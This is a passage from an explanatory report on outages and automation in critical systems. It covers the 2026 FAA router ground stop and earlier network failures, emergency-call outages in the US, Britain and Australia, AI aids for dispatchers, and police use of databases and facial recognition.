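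The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a different account on 1 December. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), he said technicians had first tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When a technician returned on 13 November, the router was still hard to configure because the main fibre line had a fault he did not know about. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line.

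Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, testified the next day. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that he blamed a misconfigured router for creating a "loop of data" and said the equipment was not defective. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that a Cisco post-mortem found the two kinds of router could work together if properly integrated. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, said its router had worked as the installer configured it.

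All three accounts could be partly right. A bad line might have pushed the router's traffic on to the copper backup, where a poor configuration let messages circulate until they overloaded the older routers. But if L3Harris is right, the manufacturer needs to supply new software; if Bedford is right, technicians need to stop when an installation goes wrong; and if Duffy is right, the contractor needs closer supervision. The companies also have money and reputations at stake, and Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, including a replacement for L3Harris's network.

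The simpler versions of each explanation do not fit the evidence well. Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out at the hearing covered by AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* that 68 installations before El Dorado had gone ahead without incident. If incompatibility between the two types of router were enough on its own to cause the problem, it should have appeared earlier, so some rarer condition must also have been needed. The faulty fibre line could be that condition, but Bedford's account concerns the line in Arkansas and does not by itself explain why the router in Amarillo also malfunctioned. Laboratory tests of both types of router, with good and bad lines and each site's settings, could distinguish between these possibilities. The FAA has overseen tests at an L3Harris laboratory, and Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate the company's management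 of the network.

The FAA had misjudged how far the flood could spread, whatever caused it. A senator asked Duffy why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon. He replied that his department had expected work at a remote site to have little or no effect on the national airspace. The FAA normally does maintenance at major control facilities at night and at remote sites by day. But a small site on a shared network can send messages to all the large ones, so the number of aircraft it serves can understate how much disruption work there could cause.

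### An earlier failure on the same network

The FAA had already had a router replacement go wrong on 19 November 2009, when Harris, which later merged into L3Harris, installed a router in Salt Lake City with an error in its settings. The error blocked about three quarters of the routes across two linked networks, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* (2009). A backup router should have taken over but didn't, according to Computerworld's *FAA glitch shines spotlight on troubled telco project*.

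Staff noticed the trouble within eight minutes but took about three more hours to find the cause. Alarms that should have warned of overworked processors did not go off. Because routes had vanished from every router in the network's backbone, engineers suspected a software fault in all of them. Another maintenance job was under way in Virginia. Engineers then reset one router repeatedly while a technician travelled to the site, and data flowed between resets. The technician removed the router card almost four hours after the outage began. This restored service, although some sites had trouble for another hour and a half.

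The effects on air traffic were milder than in 2026. The 2009 fault stopped the automatic handling of flight plans, so pilots and controllers sent them by fax and email or slowly entered them by hand. Radar, for which staff have no such substitute, kept working, as did radio, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA accepts FTI outage review panel recommendations*, and the inspector general counted 820 delayed flights.

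The two faults also worked in opposite ways, since the first removed routes and the second added too many messages. They were more alike in how they were diagnosed. Bloomberg's *L3Harris Finds Itself Back in the Spotlight After ATC Meltdown* recalls that an FAA panel criticised Harris's monitoring after 2009. In 2026 Cisco's post-mortem found that L3Harris had prolonged the disruption by being slow to detect the instability. Hindustan Times reports that an FAA employee helped to trace the problem to El Dorado, hours after it started.

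### Was the FAA's new AI tool involved?

Many people suspected AI because the FAA had extended SMART, an $875 million AI tool, to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. SMART combines flight schedules, weather and other data to predict congestion and suggest new routes. The FAA's command centre passes these suggestions to controllers, who decide whether to follow them.

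NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that Transportation Secretary Duffy and FAA head Bedford denied that the tool had played any role, and that its developer made a similar denial. All of them had an interest in defending the tool, but the technical evidence supports them. The network stabilized once L3Harris had blocked two sites with new routers, and none of the later explanations from L3Harris, Bedford or Duffy involves a learned model. The tool advises on where aircraft should fly and does not direct data across the network.

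### Levels of network autonomy

Telephone companies want software to take over more of the work that technicians did in these cases, such as noticing a fault, finding its cause and choosing a repair. TM Forum, an industry association, grades their progress from 0 to 5.

| Level | TM Forum's name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual management | Helps with monitoring; people do the rest |
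| 1 | Assisted management | Carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial autonomous network | Detects and corrects some problems in certain equipment, under set conditions |
| 3 | Conditional autonomous network | Senses changes and adjusts to meet goals set by people, within certain parts of the network |
| 4 | High autonomous network | Predicts problems and decides what to do across several parts of the network |
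| 5 | Full autonomous network | Manages every service and every part of the network throughout its life |

At Level 1, an engineer who expects a crowd at a football ground runs a script that adds capacity to the phone mast beside it. At Level 3, software notices the crowd and adds the capacity itself. At Level 4, it might predict the crowd from past matches and also reserve capacity on the cables that connect the mast to the rest of the network. Networks have automatically rerouted traffic around cut cables for decades, but this does not put them at a high level, because the scale covers the whole job of running a network.

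China Mobile, the largest mobile operator by customers, aimed to reach Level 4 by 2025. Operators that claim Level 4 often mean that they have reached it for a particular task, such as diagnosing faults in radio equipment. TM Forum has promoted Level 4 through selected "high-value scenarios". Most of the levels that operators announced in 2025 and 2026 were their own assessments or covered only part of a network, so they aren't a reliable basis for estimating the share of networks at each level.

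An average can also be misleading. Suppose one operator runs ten tasks at Level 3, while another runs five at Level 4 and five at Level 2. Both average 3.0, but the second still relies on people for much of the work in half its tasks. If recovering from a nationwide failure is one of those tasks, the operator needs to keep enough staff who can do it.

Facebook's data centres provide better evidence on automated repair than the shorter repair times that operators and their suppliers often advertise, though Facebook's networks are more uniform than a telephone company's. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza et al., 2018) found that repair software fixed more than 99% of the problems it handled on the switches connecting racks of servers, but about 75% of those on core devices, which link whole data centres to the outside. Maintenance was the most common known cause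 of the incidents that still affected Facebook's services.

These results suggest that automation works best on small, common faults, so a better average repair time can make a network look safer than it is. Suppose an operator has 990 small faults a year that take one hour each to fix, and 10 large ones that take ten hours each. The average repair time is about 65 minutes. If software cuts the small repairs to six minutes, the average falls to about 12 minutes, an improvement of more than 80%, but the large outages last as long as before. An operator that wants to show a benefit to the public should therefore report its large outages separately, along with any outages the automation caused.

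### Repairing a network that engineers cannot reach

Engineers usually repair a router remotely, over the network it belongs to. If that network fails, they can lose their monitoring screens, their login system and their connection to the faulty router at once. During Google's 2019 outage, engineers' diagnostic tools competed with customers' traffic for the few links that still worked.

Facebook had a worse version of this problem on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command to check spare capacity disconnected the links between all of the company's data centres. An auditing program should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew their own BGP routes, as they were designed to do when their network connection appears faulty. This works well when one site has a problem, but that day every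 site withdrew its routes at once, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

Facebook's engineers could not reach the routers by the normal path, and many of the internal tools they would have used also needed DNS. The company's separate emergency network was down as well, so it had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook later said that security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

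A separate management network, which engineers call out-of-band, is meant to let them log in to a router even when it is passing no traffic. In a typical design, a small device at each site plugs into the router's maintenance port and has its own line to the operations centre, ideally from another company. This works only if everything else the engineer needs is separate too, including power, passwords and the address directory. Rogers, a Canadian operator whose management network relied on its main one, lost access to both in 2022. Operators also have to guard the extra line closely, because an attacker who gets into it can control the routers.

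Some routers offer a cheaper safeguard for planned changes. The engineer applies the new settings with a timer, often set to ten minutes, and the router restores the old ones unless the engineer logs back in to confirm. This works even if the change has cut the engineer off, because the router needs no outside connection to undo it. The timer is less useful if the harm appears elsewhere on the network, because the engineer may see the router working normally and confirm the change.

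Most of the delay in ending the FAA's ground stop came before L3Harris knew that El Dorado and Amarillo were the source of the flood. L3Harris could block them once it knew, so access alone would not have ended the ground stop much sooner. A separate network therefore also needs to carry the routers' alarms and traffic counts, so that engineers can see where a flood starts when the main network is too congested to deliver that data.

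## Emergency response: call routing, dispatch and public warnings

Staff at an emergency call centre may not be able to tell when a network is losing calls on the way to them, because their phones just ring less often, as they would on a quiet night. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, could tell on 13 November 2026 that their radio and radar had become unreliable, because they were using them.

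### The path of an emergency call

In the United States, a call to 911 goes straight to a local call centre. In Britain, an operator at BT, the country's largest telecoms company, answers 999, asks which service the caller needs, and transfers the call to a police, fire or ambulance control room. Telstra operators do the same in Australia for Triple Zero (000). The automated steps are much the same in all three countries.

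| Step | What the system decides | If it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Handset | Identifies an emergency number, and looks for another operator's network if its own is unavailable | The caller hears silence or an error tone and has to find another phone |
| Telephone network | Gives the call priority and sends it towards the emergency service | The call never leaves the network, and the call centre does not know about it |
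| Routing system | Picks the call centre that covers the caller's location | Calls go nowhere unless a second router takes over |
| Caller location | Estimates where the phone is and sends the position to the centre | The call-taker has to ask, which is hard if the caller is lost or cannot speak |
| Call centre | Queues calls and gives each one to a free call-taker | Calls wait, drop or go to another centre |
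| Dispatch software | Ranks incidents by urgency and proposes a crew | Staff use cards, maps and radio |
| Vehicle terminal | Shows the crew an address and a route, and reports their position | The dispatcher reads out the address by radio |

Everyone dials the same emergency number, so calls have to be routed by the caller's location. *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes an American system in which the router looks up that location in a database before it picks a call centre. A landline has an address on file. For a mobile phone, the system once had little more to go on than which mast the phone was using, and a rural mast can cover many square kilometres. Most smartphones now turn on positioning when someone dials an emergency number and send their location automatically.

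Staff can do the last steps in the table by hand, but they can't write down a call that never reached them.

### London, 1992: dispatch software that lost track of ambulances

The London Ambulance Service switched to new dispatch software on the morning of 26 October 1992. Until then, staff had written each call on a paper form and chosen an ambulance themselves. The new software tracked the vehicles and worked out which one to send. The official inquiry, which reported in February 1993, found that neither the software nor its users had been ready.

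The software needed a nearly perfect record of where every ambulance was and what it was doing. Crews updated this record by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. Some pressed the wrong button, and some messages did not get through. As the record became less accurate, the software sent two ambulances to one patient, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. It also sent staff warnings so fast that older ones scrolled off the screen. Waiting patients rang again, which added to the queue, and crews with questions tied up the radio.

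Managers went back to a partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October. The inquiry concluded that on those two days the computer had mostly worked as its designers intended and had not broken down, but that the design had serious flaws.

The dispatch computer broke down just after 2 am on 4 November. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle and never released it. When the memory ran out, the system froze. A standby server should have taken over but didn't. Nobody had properly tested the switchover, and staff returned to paper.

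The inquiry did not count failed calls, although such counts are available for later outages. Newspapers claimed that the delays had killed 20 to 30 people, but the inquiry did not confirm that number. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

### The United States, 2014: a counter that reached its limit

Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, a routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, stopped delivering calls to 81 local 911 centres in seven states. More than 6,600 calls failed over the next six hours, in areas with more than 11 million residents. A contractor called Intrado ran the routing centre for telephone companies, including CenturyLink.

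Intrado's software numbered each call to be sent over an older type of phone line. The programmers had capped the count at 40 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying*. When the count reached that limit, the software stopped assigning lines and callers heard a fast busy signal. The cause was an ordinary programming error and did not involve machine learning.

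The routing system raised thousands of alarms, starting an hour after the first calls failed. But Intrado had kept a default setting that ranked them as minor, and the monitoring software bundled them into a summary. Staff were also dealing with an unrelated 911 failure in Oregon, which they mistook for part of the same problem.

Intrado had a second routing centre in Miami that could have taken the calls straight away. The automatic switch to Miami did not operate because the system had classified the fault as minor. Staff made the switch by hand at about 6 am, and service returned almost at once.

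Other companies had spotted the problem hours earlier by looking at the calls themselves. AT&T saw that 911 calls were timing out after they reached Intrado. TCS, which handled caller locations for Comcast, usually received a request from the call centre for each caller's address. That morning, an alarm went off because TCS received far fewer requests than there had been calls. Knight Capital had no similar check on its orders in 2012.

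The outage was so widespread because Intrado had centralised the routing for many states at two sites. Washington State had once used about ten routers of its own, but by 2014 its 911 calls went to Colorado or Florida and back, which cost the telephone company less. Neighbouring call centres that might have covered for each other therefore failed together. In parts of northern California, where the fault affected only some mobile customers, call centres did not learn of the outage until FCC investigators contacted them.

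The FCC found no sign that anyone had died in the multi-state 911 outage, but the missed calls reportedly included some about domestic violence (Benton Institute, *FCC Fines CenturyLink and Intrado $17.4 Million For Multi-State 911 Outage*). CenturyLink agreed to pay $16 million and Intrado $1.4 million. The FCC concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the failure.

### Britain, 2023: a backup that staff did not know how to use

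On 25 June 2023, a mistake in a settings file disrupted the system that BT's operators use to answer 999 calls. It logged operators out, cut callers off and dropped some calls during transfer to the emergency services, according to ITV News' *BT fined £17.5 million for 'catastrophic failure' of 999 call system* (2024). Between 06:24 and 16:56, more than 12,000 callers made nearly 14,000 unsuccessful call attempts, according to *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

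BT had a separate backup platform for this kind of emergency. Its staff first tried to move calls there and failed, because the instructions were poor and they did not know the procedure well. They succeeded about two and a half hours after the fault began. The platform then struggled with the number of calls, and BT did not fully restore the service until late afternoon. Ofcom also found that BT lacked adequate warning systems and procedures for judging how serious the fault was.

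Ofcom received no confirmed reports of serious harm, though it considered the potential harm extremely significant. The fault was in a settings file, and Ofcom did not attribute any of the failure to a machine learning model.

### Australia, 2025: emergency calls that failed while others went through

On 18 September 2025, most emergency calls failed for almost 14 hours in part of the network run by Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company. Of 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero, only 150 connected. TelSoc's *News and Events* reports these figures from a review by the business executive Kerry Schott, commissioned by Optus.

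Optus had asked its contractor, Nokia, to upgrade a series of firewalls, which filter traffic between parts of a network. Fifteen upgrades had gone well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the review. For the sixteenth, an engineer decided to isolate the equipment first as a precaution, which was safe only if someone also diverted the traffic. Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that left out this step, and three reviewers missed the omission. Ordinary calls soon took another path, but emergency calls did not, because each one required a new registration with the network.

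A phone that can't reach its own network is supposed to place an emergency call through another operator. Only 66 callers got through this way. The review looked closely at a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying before it looks for an alternative. Optus had cut this from 600 seconds to 10 so that one model of Google phone could retry sooner after a failed call. The shorter limit seems to have made it harder for phones to switch networks. Some phones also wasted time searching for 3G, which Australia had shut down. Switching often took 40 to 60 seconds, and Schott doubted that people in an emergency would wait that long in silence. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that she still found the failures puzzling, because phones of the same model sometimes connected and sometimes did not.

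Alerts began within minutes of the change. Nokia's staff assumed the planned work had set off the first one. Optus asked about a second alert half an hour later, but nobody investigated. Five customers then rang Optus to say they couldn't reach Triple Zero. The operators followed a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on. Optus tested the service only after South Australia's ambulance service raised the problem at 1:31 pm, and restored it within the hour. Even then, according to communications official James Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Optus told the government that the fault had affected up to 10 calls.

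Optus had been monitoring Triple Zero calls only as a national total. Suppose a company normally connects 6,000 emergency calls a day nationwide, including 600 from one region. If 450 of the regional calls fail, the regional total falls by 75%, but the national total falls by only 7.5%, which could be mistaken for a quiet day. Test phones in each state that rang Triple Zero every few minutes would find such a fault even sooner than regional totals would. Optus would need to agree the test calls with the regulator, because Australian rules require companies to limit calls that are not for real emergencies.

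Optus initially linked four deaths to the outage, but police later told the company that only two were linked. The link does not establish that either person would have survived if the call had connected.

Schott attributed the outage to at least ten mistakes and to "a lack of care about a critical service". Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who isolated the firewall followed the approved procedure correctly, and that the review never explains why Nokia chose that procedure. This is a good objection, because engineers who saw alerts during planned work could attribute them to that work, and telling them to take more care will not help them recognise the next alert that matters. But the review also identified some causes that Optus can fix without knowing what anyone was thinking, such as the national total and the call-centre script. Like the British failure, this one involved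 no learned model.

The Australian regulator, ACMA, sued Optus in July 2026, alleging that the company breached its duties on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). The court has not yet ruled. A fault in a Telstra server that keeps the network's clocks in step blocked some Triple Zero calls in 2026, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026). The server may have been 20 years old and would have cost about $30,000 to replace. On 11 September 2026, a 76-minute fault at Optus again disrupted some emergency calls, according to The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*.

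### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

Emergency call centres have mostly used learned models as decision aids for call-takers. Cardiac arrest was an obvious place to start because the chance of survival falls with every minute, and a caller can begin chest compressions at once if the dispatcher recognises the arrest. Callers often don't realise that the patient's heart has stopped pumping. They may say that the patient has fainted, or mistake occasional gasps for breathing.

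*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a model on live calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. The model analysed 169,049 calls and identified 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. For each suspected case, the researchers randomly assigned the dispatcher either to see an alert or to work as usual.

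| | Calls the model flagged | Confirmed cardiac arrests | Arrests the dispatcher recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher saw the alert | 2,581 | 318 | 296 (93.1%) |
| Dispatcher saw no alert | 2,661 | 336 | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance. If the alerts had no effect, about 15% of such trials would still show a gap at least that large. The alerts did not make recognition significantly faster either.

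Across all calls, however, the model detected 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers working without it detected 77.5%. Those percentages include calls that the model did not flag, which the randomised comparison left out. Among the calls it flagged, dispatchers already recognised nine arrests in ten unaided, so the alerts could have helped only about one patient in ten.

Dispatchers who saw an alert still failed to recognise 22 of the 318 cardiac arrests. They had some reason to doubt the alerts, because only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed arrest. After repeated false alarms, a dispatcher may trust the caller's account over an alert. The trial did not establish whether this happened, and better training or fewer false alarms might have changed the result.

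Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2019, so the 85.0% figure does not describe what a current model could do. The trial is still useful because it measured the effect on dispatchers' decisions, which a test on recorded calls cannot do.

### AI call-takers, translation and triage

By 2025, some American emergency call centres were using AI to talk to callers, though mainly on their non-emergency lines. The same staff often answer both emergency and non-emergency calls, and many centres are understaffed. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that more than a dozen centres had installed a voice assistant from a start-up called Aurelian. The assistant takes reports of noise, bad parking and lost wallets, and is supposed to transfer urgent calls to a person.

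The transfer of emergency calls most needs testing, because people do ring the wrong number in an emergency. Suppose a centre sends 100,000 calls a year to an assistant and 1% of them, or 1,000, are emergencies. An assistant that recognises 98% of those would miss about 20. The centre would have to check a sample of the calls the assistant did not transfer, because a figure for staff hours saved would not reveal the missed emergencies.

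A call-taker who doesn't share the caller's language usually brings in a telephone interpreter, which takes time, while software can start translating within seconds. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, agreed in late 2025 to buy Prepared and Carbyne, two suppliers of live transcription and translation. Most of the published claims about such products come from the suppliers and the call centres that use them.

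Independent studies of related tools suggest what emergency call centres should check in translation and transcription software. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira et al., 2021) reported that native speakers of seven languages judged the software to have preserved the meaning of written hospital instructions 82.5% of the time, ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian. Today's software is better and a phone call is a different task, but a centre still needs results for each language its callers speak. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition model invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the recordings tested in 2023. This happened more often in recordings with long pauses, and callers who are frightened or hiding may pause often.

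A large experiment with the British public produced a gap like the one in Copenhagen, this time in triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs help. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people who used whatever source or method they would normally use. Participants often left out details the chatbot needed.

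Trained call-takers ask for those details, so they might do better with the same software. Stronger chatbots have since replaced the ones in the study, but even a stronger model can't take account of a symptom that nobody has mentioned. A buyer who relied on the 94.9% figure would have badly overestimated the benefit.

### Public warnings

Authorities also use mobile networks to warn the public. They usually do this by cell broadcast, which sends one message from every mast in a chosen area to all phones in range. It doesn't require a list of phone numbers and still works when calls are congesting the network. An official normally decides whether to send a flood or fire warning. There is no time for that in an earthquake, so software detects the first tremors and sends the warning automatically, sometimes only seconds before the strong shaking arrives.

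Los Angeles County issued both a late warning and a false one within three days in January 2025. The Eaton fire broke out on the evening of 7 January, but western Altadena, where nearly all of the fire's deaths occurred, did not receive an evacuation order until about 3:25 the next morning, roughly nine hours later. Officials had the technology to send the order earlier. A review for the county by the consultancy McChrystal Group blamed the delay on outdated policies, unclear responsibilities and too few staff.

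On 9 January, the county tried to warn people near another fire but sent the message to nearly 10 million phones. Staff had marked the correct area on a map. According to a report published that May by Congressman Robert Garcia, the warning software, made by Genasys, failed to transmit the area, probably because of a network disruption. It also did not alert staff that the area was missing. The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later.

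A late warning can leave people with no time to escape, while false warnings gradually lead people to ignore alerts or switch them off. Reducing one error can make the other worse. For example, requiring two officials to approve every message would prevent some false alarms but delay some evacuations. The Genasys fault could have been prevented without that compromise, because the software could have checked in a fraction of a second whether a message had an area attached and refused to send it if not.

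## Law enforcement: shared databases, face matching and crime forecasts

An officer who stops a car usually knows nothing about the driver, but can check a national database and learn within seconds whether the car is stolen or the driver is wanted. If records go missing, the officer may walk up to the car without a warning that police once had on file. An innocent person can also end up in jail when officers believe a system's wrong answer.

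### The Police National Computer, January 2021

The Police National Computer (PNC), built in 1974, is the UK's main store of criminal records. It holds data on about 13.2 million people, according to BBC News' *Deleted police records were on outdated 1970s IT system*. Almost every police activity involves a check on it, as Hogan-Howe, McKinnon and Paton (2021) note in their *Independent Review* for the Home Office, the ministry that runs the PNC. They also found that it had been available 99.95% of the time over three years, equivalent to about four hours of downtime a year.

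On 9 January 2021, the UK's Police National Computer (PNC) wrongly deleted the records of 112,697 people. Engineers had written a program to delete records from cases that ended in no further action, once police could no longer legally hold them. An error in the program, which was ordinary code with no machine learning, made it delete the wrong records. Two linked databases also lost 26,329 DNA records and 195 sets of fingerprints.

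Missing records can be harder to notice than a crash. If someone's only record is missing, an officer who looks them up gets the same result as for a person who never had one. The teams that ran the DNA and fingerprint databases raised the alarm, and Hogan-Howe and colleagues were unsure when the PNC's own staff would otherwise have noticed the loss. The Home Office wrongly gave the all-clear after the first alert. Police forces did not receive a list of the affected records until 7 February.

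The government eventually recovered every record, a minister confirmed in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th May 2021* (2021). The review found no sign that anyone had been harmed or had escaped justice. Its recommendations included having the PNC automatically suspend any process that tries to delete more than a set number of records.

### How a face search works

British forces also share the Police National Database, a separate system that pools their intelligence. It contains about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people taken at police stations after arrest. Police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an accuracy test. A search has six steps:

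1. **Image.** An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera.
2. **Template.** A learned model converts the face into a list of numbers. Developers train it so that two photographs of one person produce similar lists.
3. **Similarity score.** The software compares this template with every template in the database and scores how alike each pair is.
4. **Threshold.** It discards every pair that scores below a set level.
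5. **Candidate list.** It ranks the remaining faces, with the highest score first.
6. **Officer's decision.** A trained operator compares the faces by eye. An investigator then looks for other evidence before deciding whether to act.

Suppose the database has one million faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Each search makes a million comparisons, so it produces about 10 false candidates. If the offender is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 people on the list. If he isn't in the database because he has never been arrested, everyone on the list is innocent. With 19 million faces and the same error rate, the list would have about 190 false candidates.

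### What the accuracy tests found

Real software does much better than that. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm that police were using on the national database. It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images. Without a threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then removed each volunteer's own picture from the set and searched again, so that any match was false.

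| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches when the person was absent: all volunteers | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds more offenders, but it also puts more innocent people on the list. The risk of a false match falls on people already in the database, particularly those who resemble the person police are looking for.

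These results probably overstate how well the software performs in practice. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike much security footage, and the test database was about a hundredth of the size of the real one. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall figure of 2.7% is equivalent to roughly one false match in 6.6 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 19 million images would produce about three false matches. This estimate is rough because the police database has a different mix of people and photographs.

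Police raised the threshold in November 2024 after learning of the bias, then lowered it again later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had complained about getting fewer potential suspects at the higher setting. The complaint had some basis, because a threshold of 0.90 missed about one person in twelve in the laboratory's test. But forces could, for example, have kept the higher threshold for routine searches and lowered it only for the most serious crimes. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

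### Wrongful arrests

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 after a false face match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). There may be more, because some defendants never learn that police used the software. The table gives three cases from Reason, ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) and Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*.

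| Person arrested | What police had besides the match | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, for cheque fraud in Kentucky | Nothing, according to his lawsuit | Whether he was at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
| Angela Lipps of Tennessee, for bank fraud in North Dakota | Her driving licence photo and social media accounts | Her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time |
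| Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, for selling a stolen car in Florida | A photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother | His time cards, which showed that he was at work |

Richardson spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The software had rated him an 85% match, which does not mean an 85% chance that he was the man in the footage. The sheriff's office denied that the match had decided the case.

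The ACLU argues that a false face match keeps a later photo line-up from being independent evidence. The software picks a suspect because he looks like the offender. Police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble that suspect, so he may well be the closest likeness to the offender that the witness sees. Comparing Lipps's driving licence photo with the footage had the same weakness. A time card or bank record is better evidence because it does not depend on the suspect's appearance.

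In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. The court has yet to decide whether the detective did what the lawsuit alleges. The police department's policy already treated a match as only a lead.

British rules also treat matches as intelligence rather than evidence, but officers do not always know this. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The inspectorate could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches, but 22 of the 43 forces in England and Wales sent incomplete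 figures or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

### What police gain from face matching

Searches like these save time. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect took minutes with the software and about fourteen days without it. Police also use the software to identify missing people and the dead. Without it, they would often have to rely on witnesses or public appeals, and mistaken witnesses have sent many innocent people to prison.

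It is harder to tell how many more crimes the technology helps police solve. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls it a valuable investigative tool when used appropriately. Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, but the inspectorate, quoted in Biometric Update, said they "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from using the technology. Forces could find out by recording what happened after each search, including whether the suspect was charged or cleared.

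Police use live facial recognition to find wanted people. Cameras scan a crowd, software compares each face with a watchlist, and officers decide within seconds whether to stop someone. Use of the technology has grown quickly. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) cites a consultancy's count of 613 deployments in England and Wales since 2015, 463 of them in 2024 and 2025.

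London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The table compares the force's results, as reported by Parliament's research office, POST, with those of trials described in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* and in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

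| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | More than 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Western Australia Police, 2026 | More than 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 3.8% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | More than 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Police usually report false alerts as a share of all the faces scanned, which for the Metropolitan Police is 0.0003%. This measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the figures in the last column, which depend heavily on how many wanted people walk past. None of these figures shows how many wanted people the cameras missed.

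Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. The force said this was not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Its significance depends on the racial makeup of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about 5% of the time. If only one in seven were, roughly the Black share of London's population, this would almost never happen by chance.

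IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports that facial recognition cameras fixed in the street led to about 170 arrests during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and that the force credited them with a 10.5% fall in crime compared with a year earlier. The arrests are easier to attribute to the cameras than the fall in crime, which might have happened without them, and a comparison with similar town centres would help to settle this. The British government plans a law that would set out specific powers and duties for such technology and create an independent oversight body, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

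### How crime forecasting works

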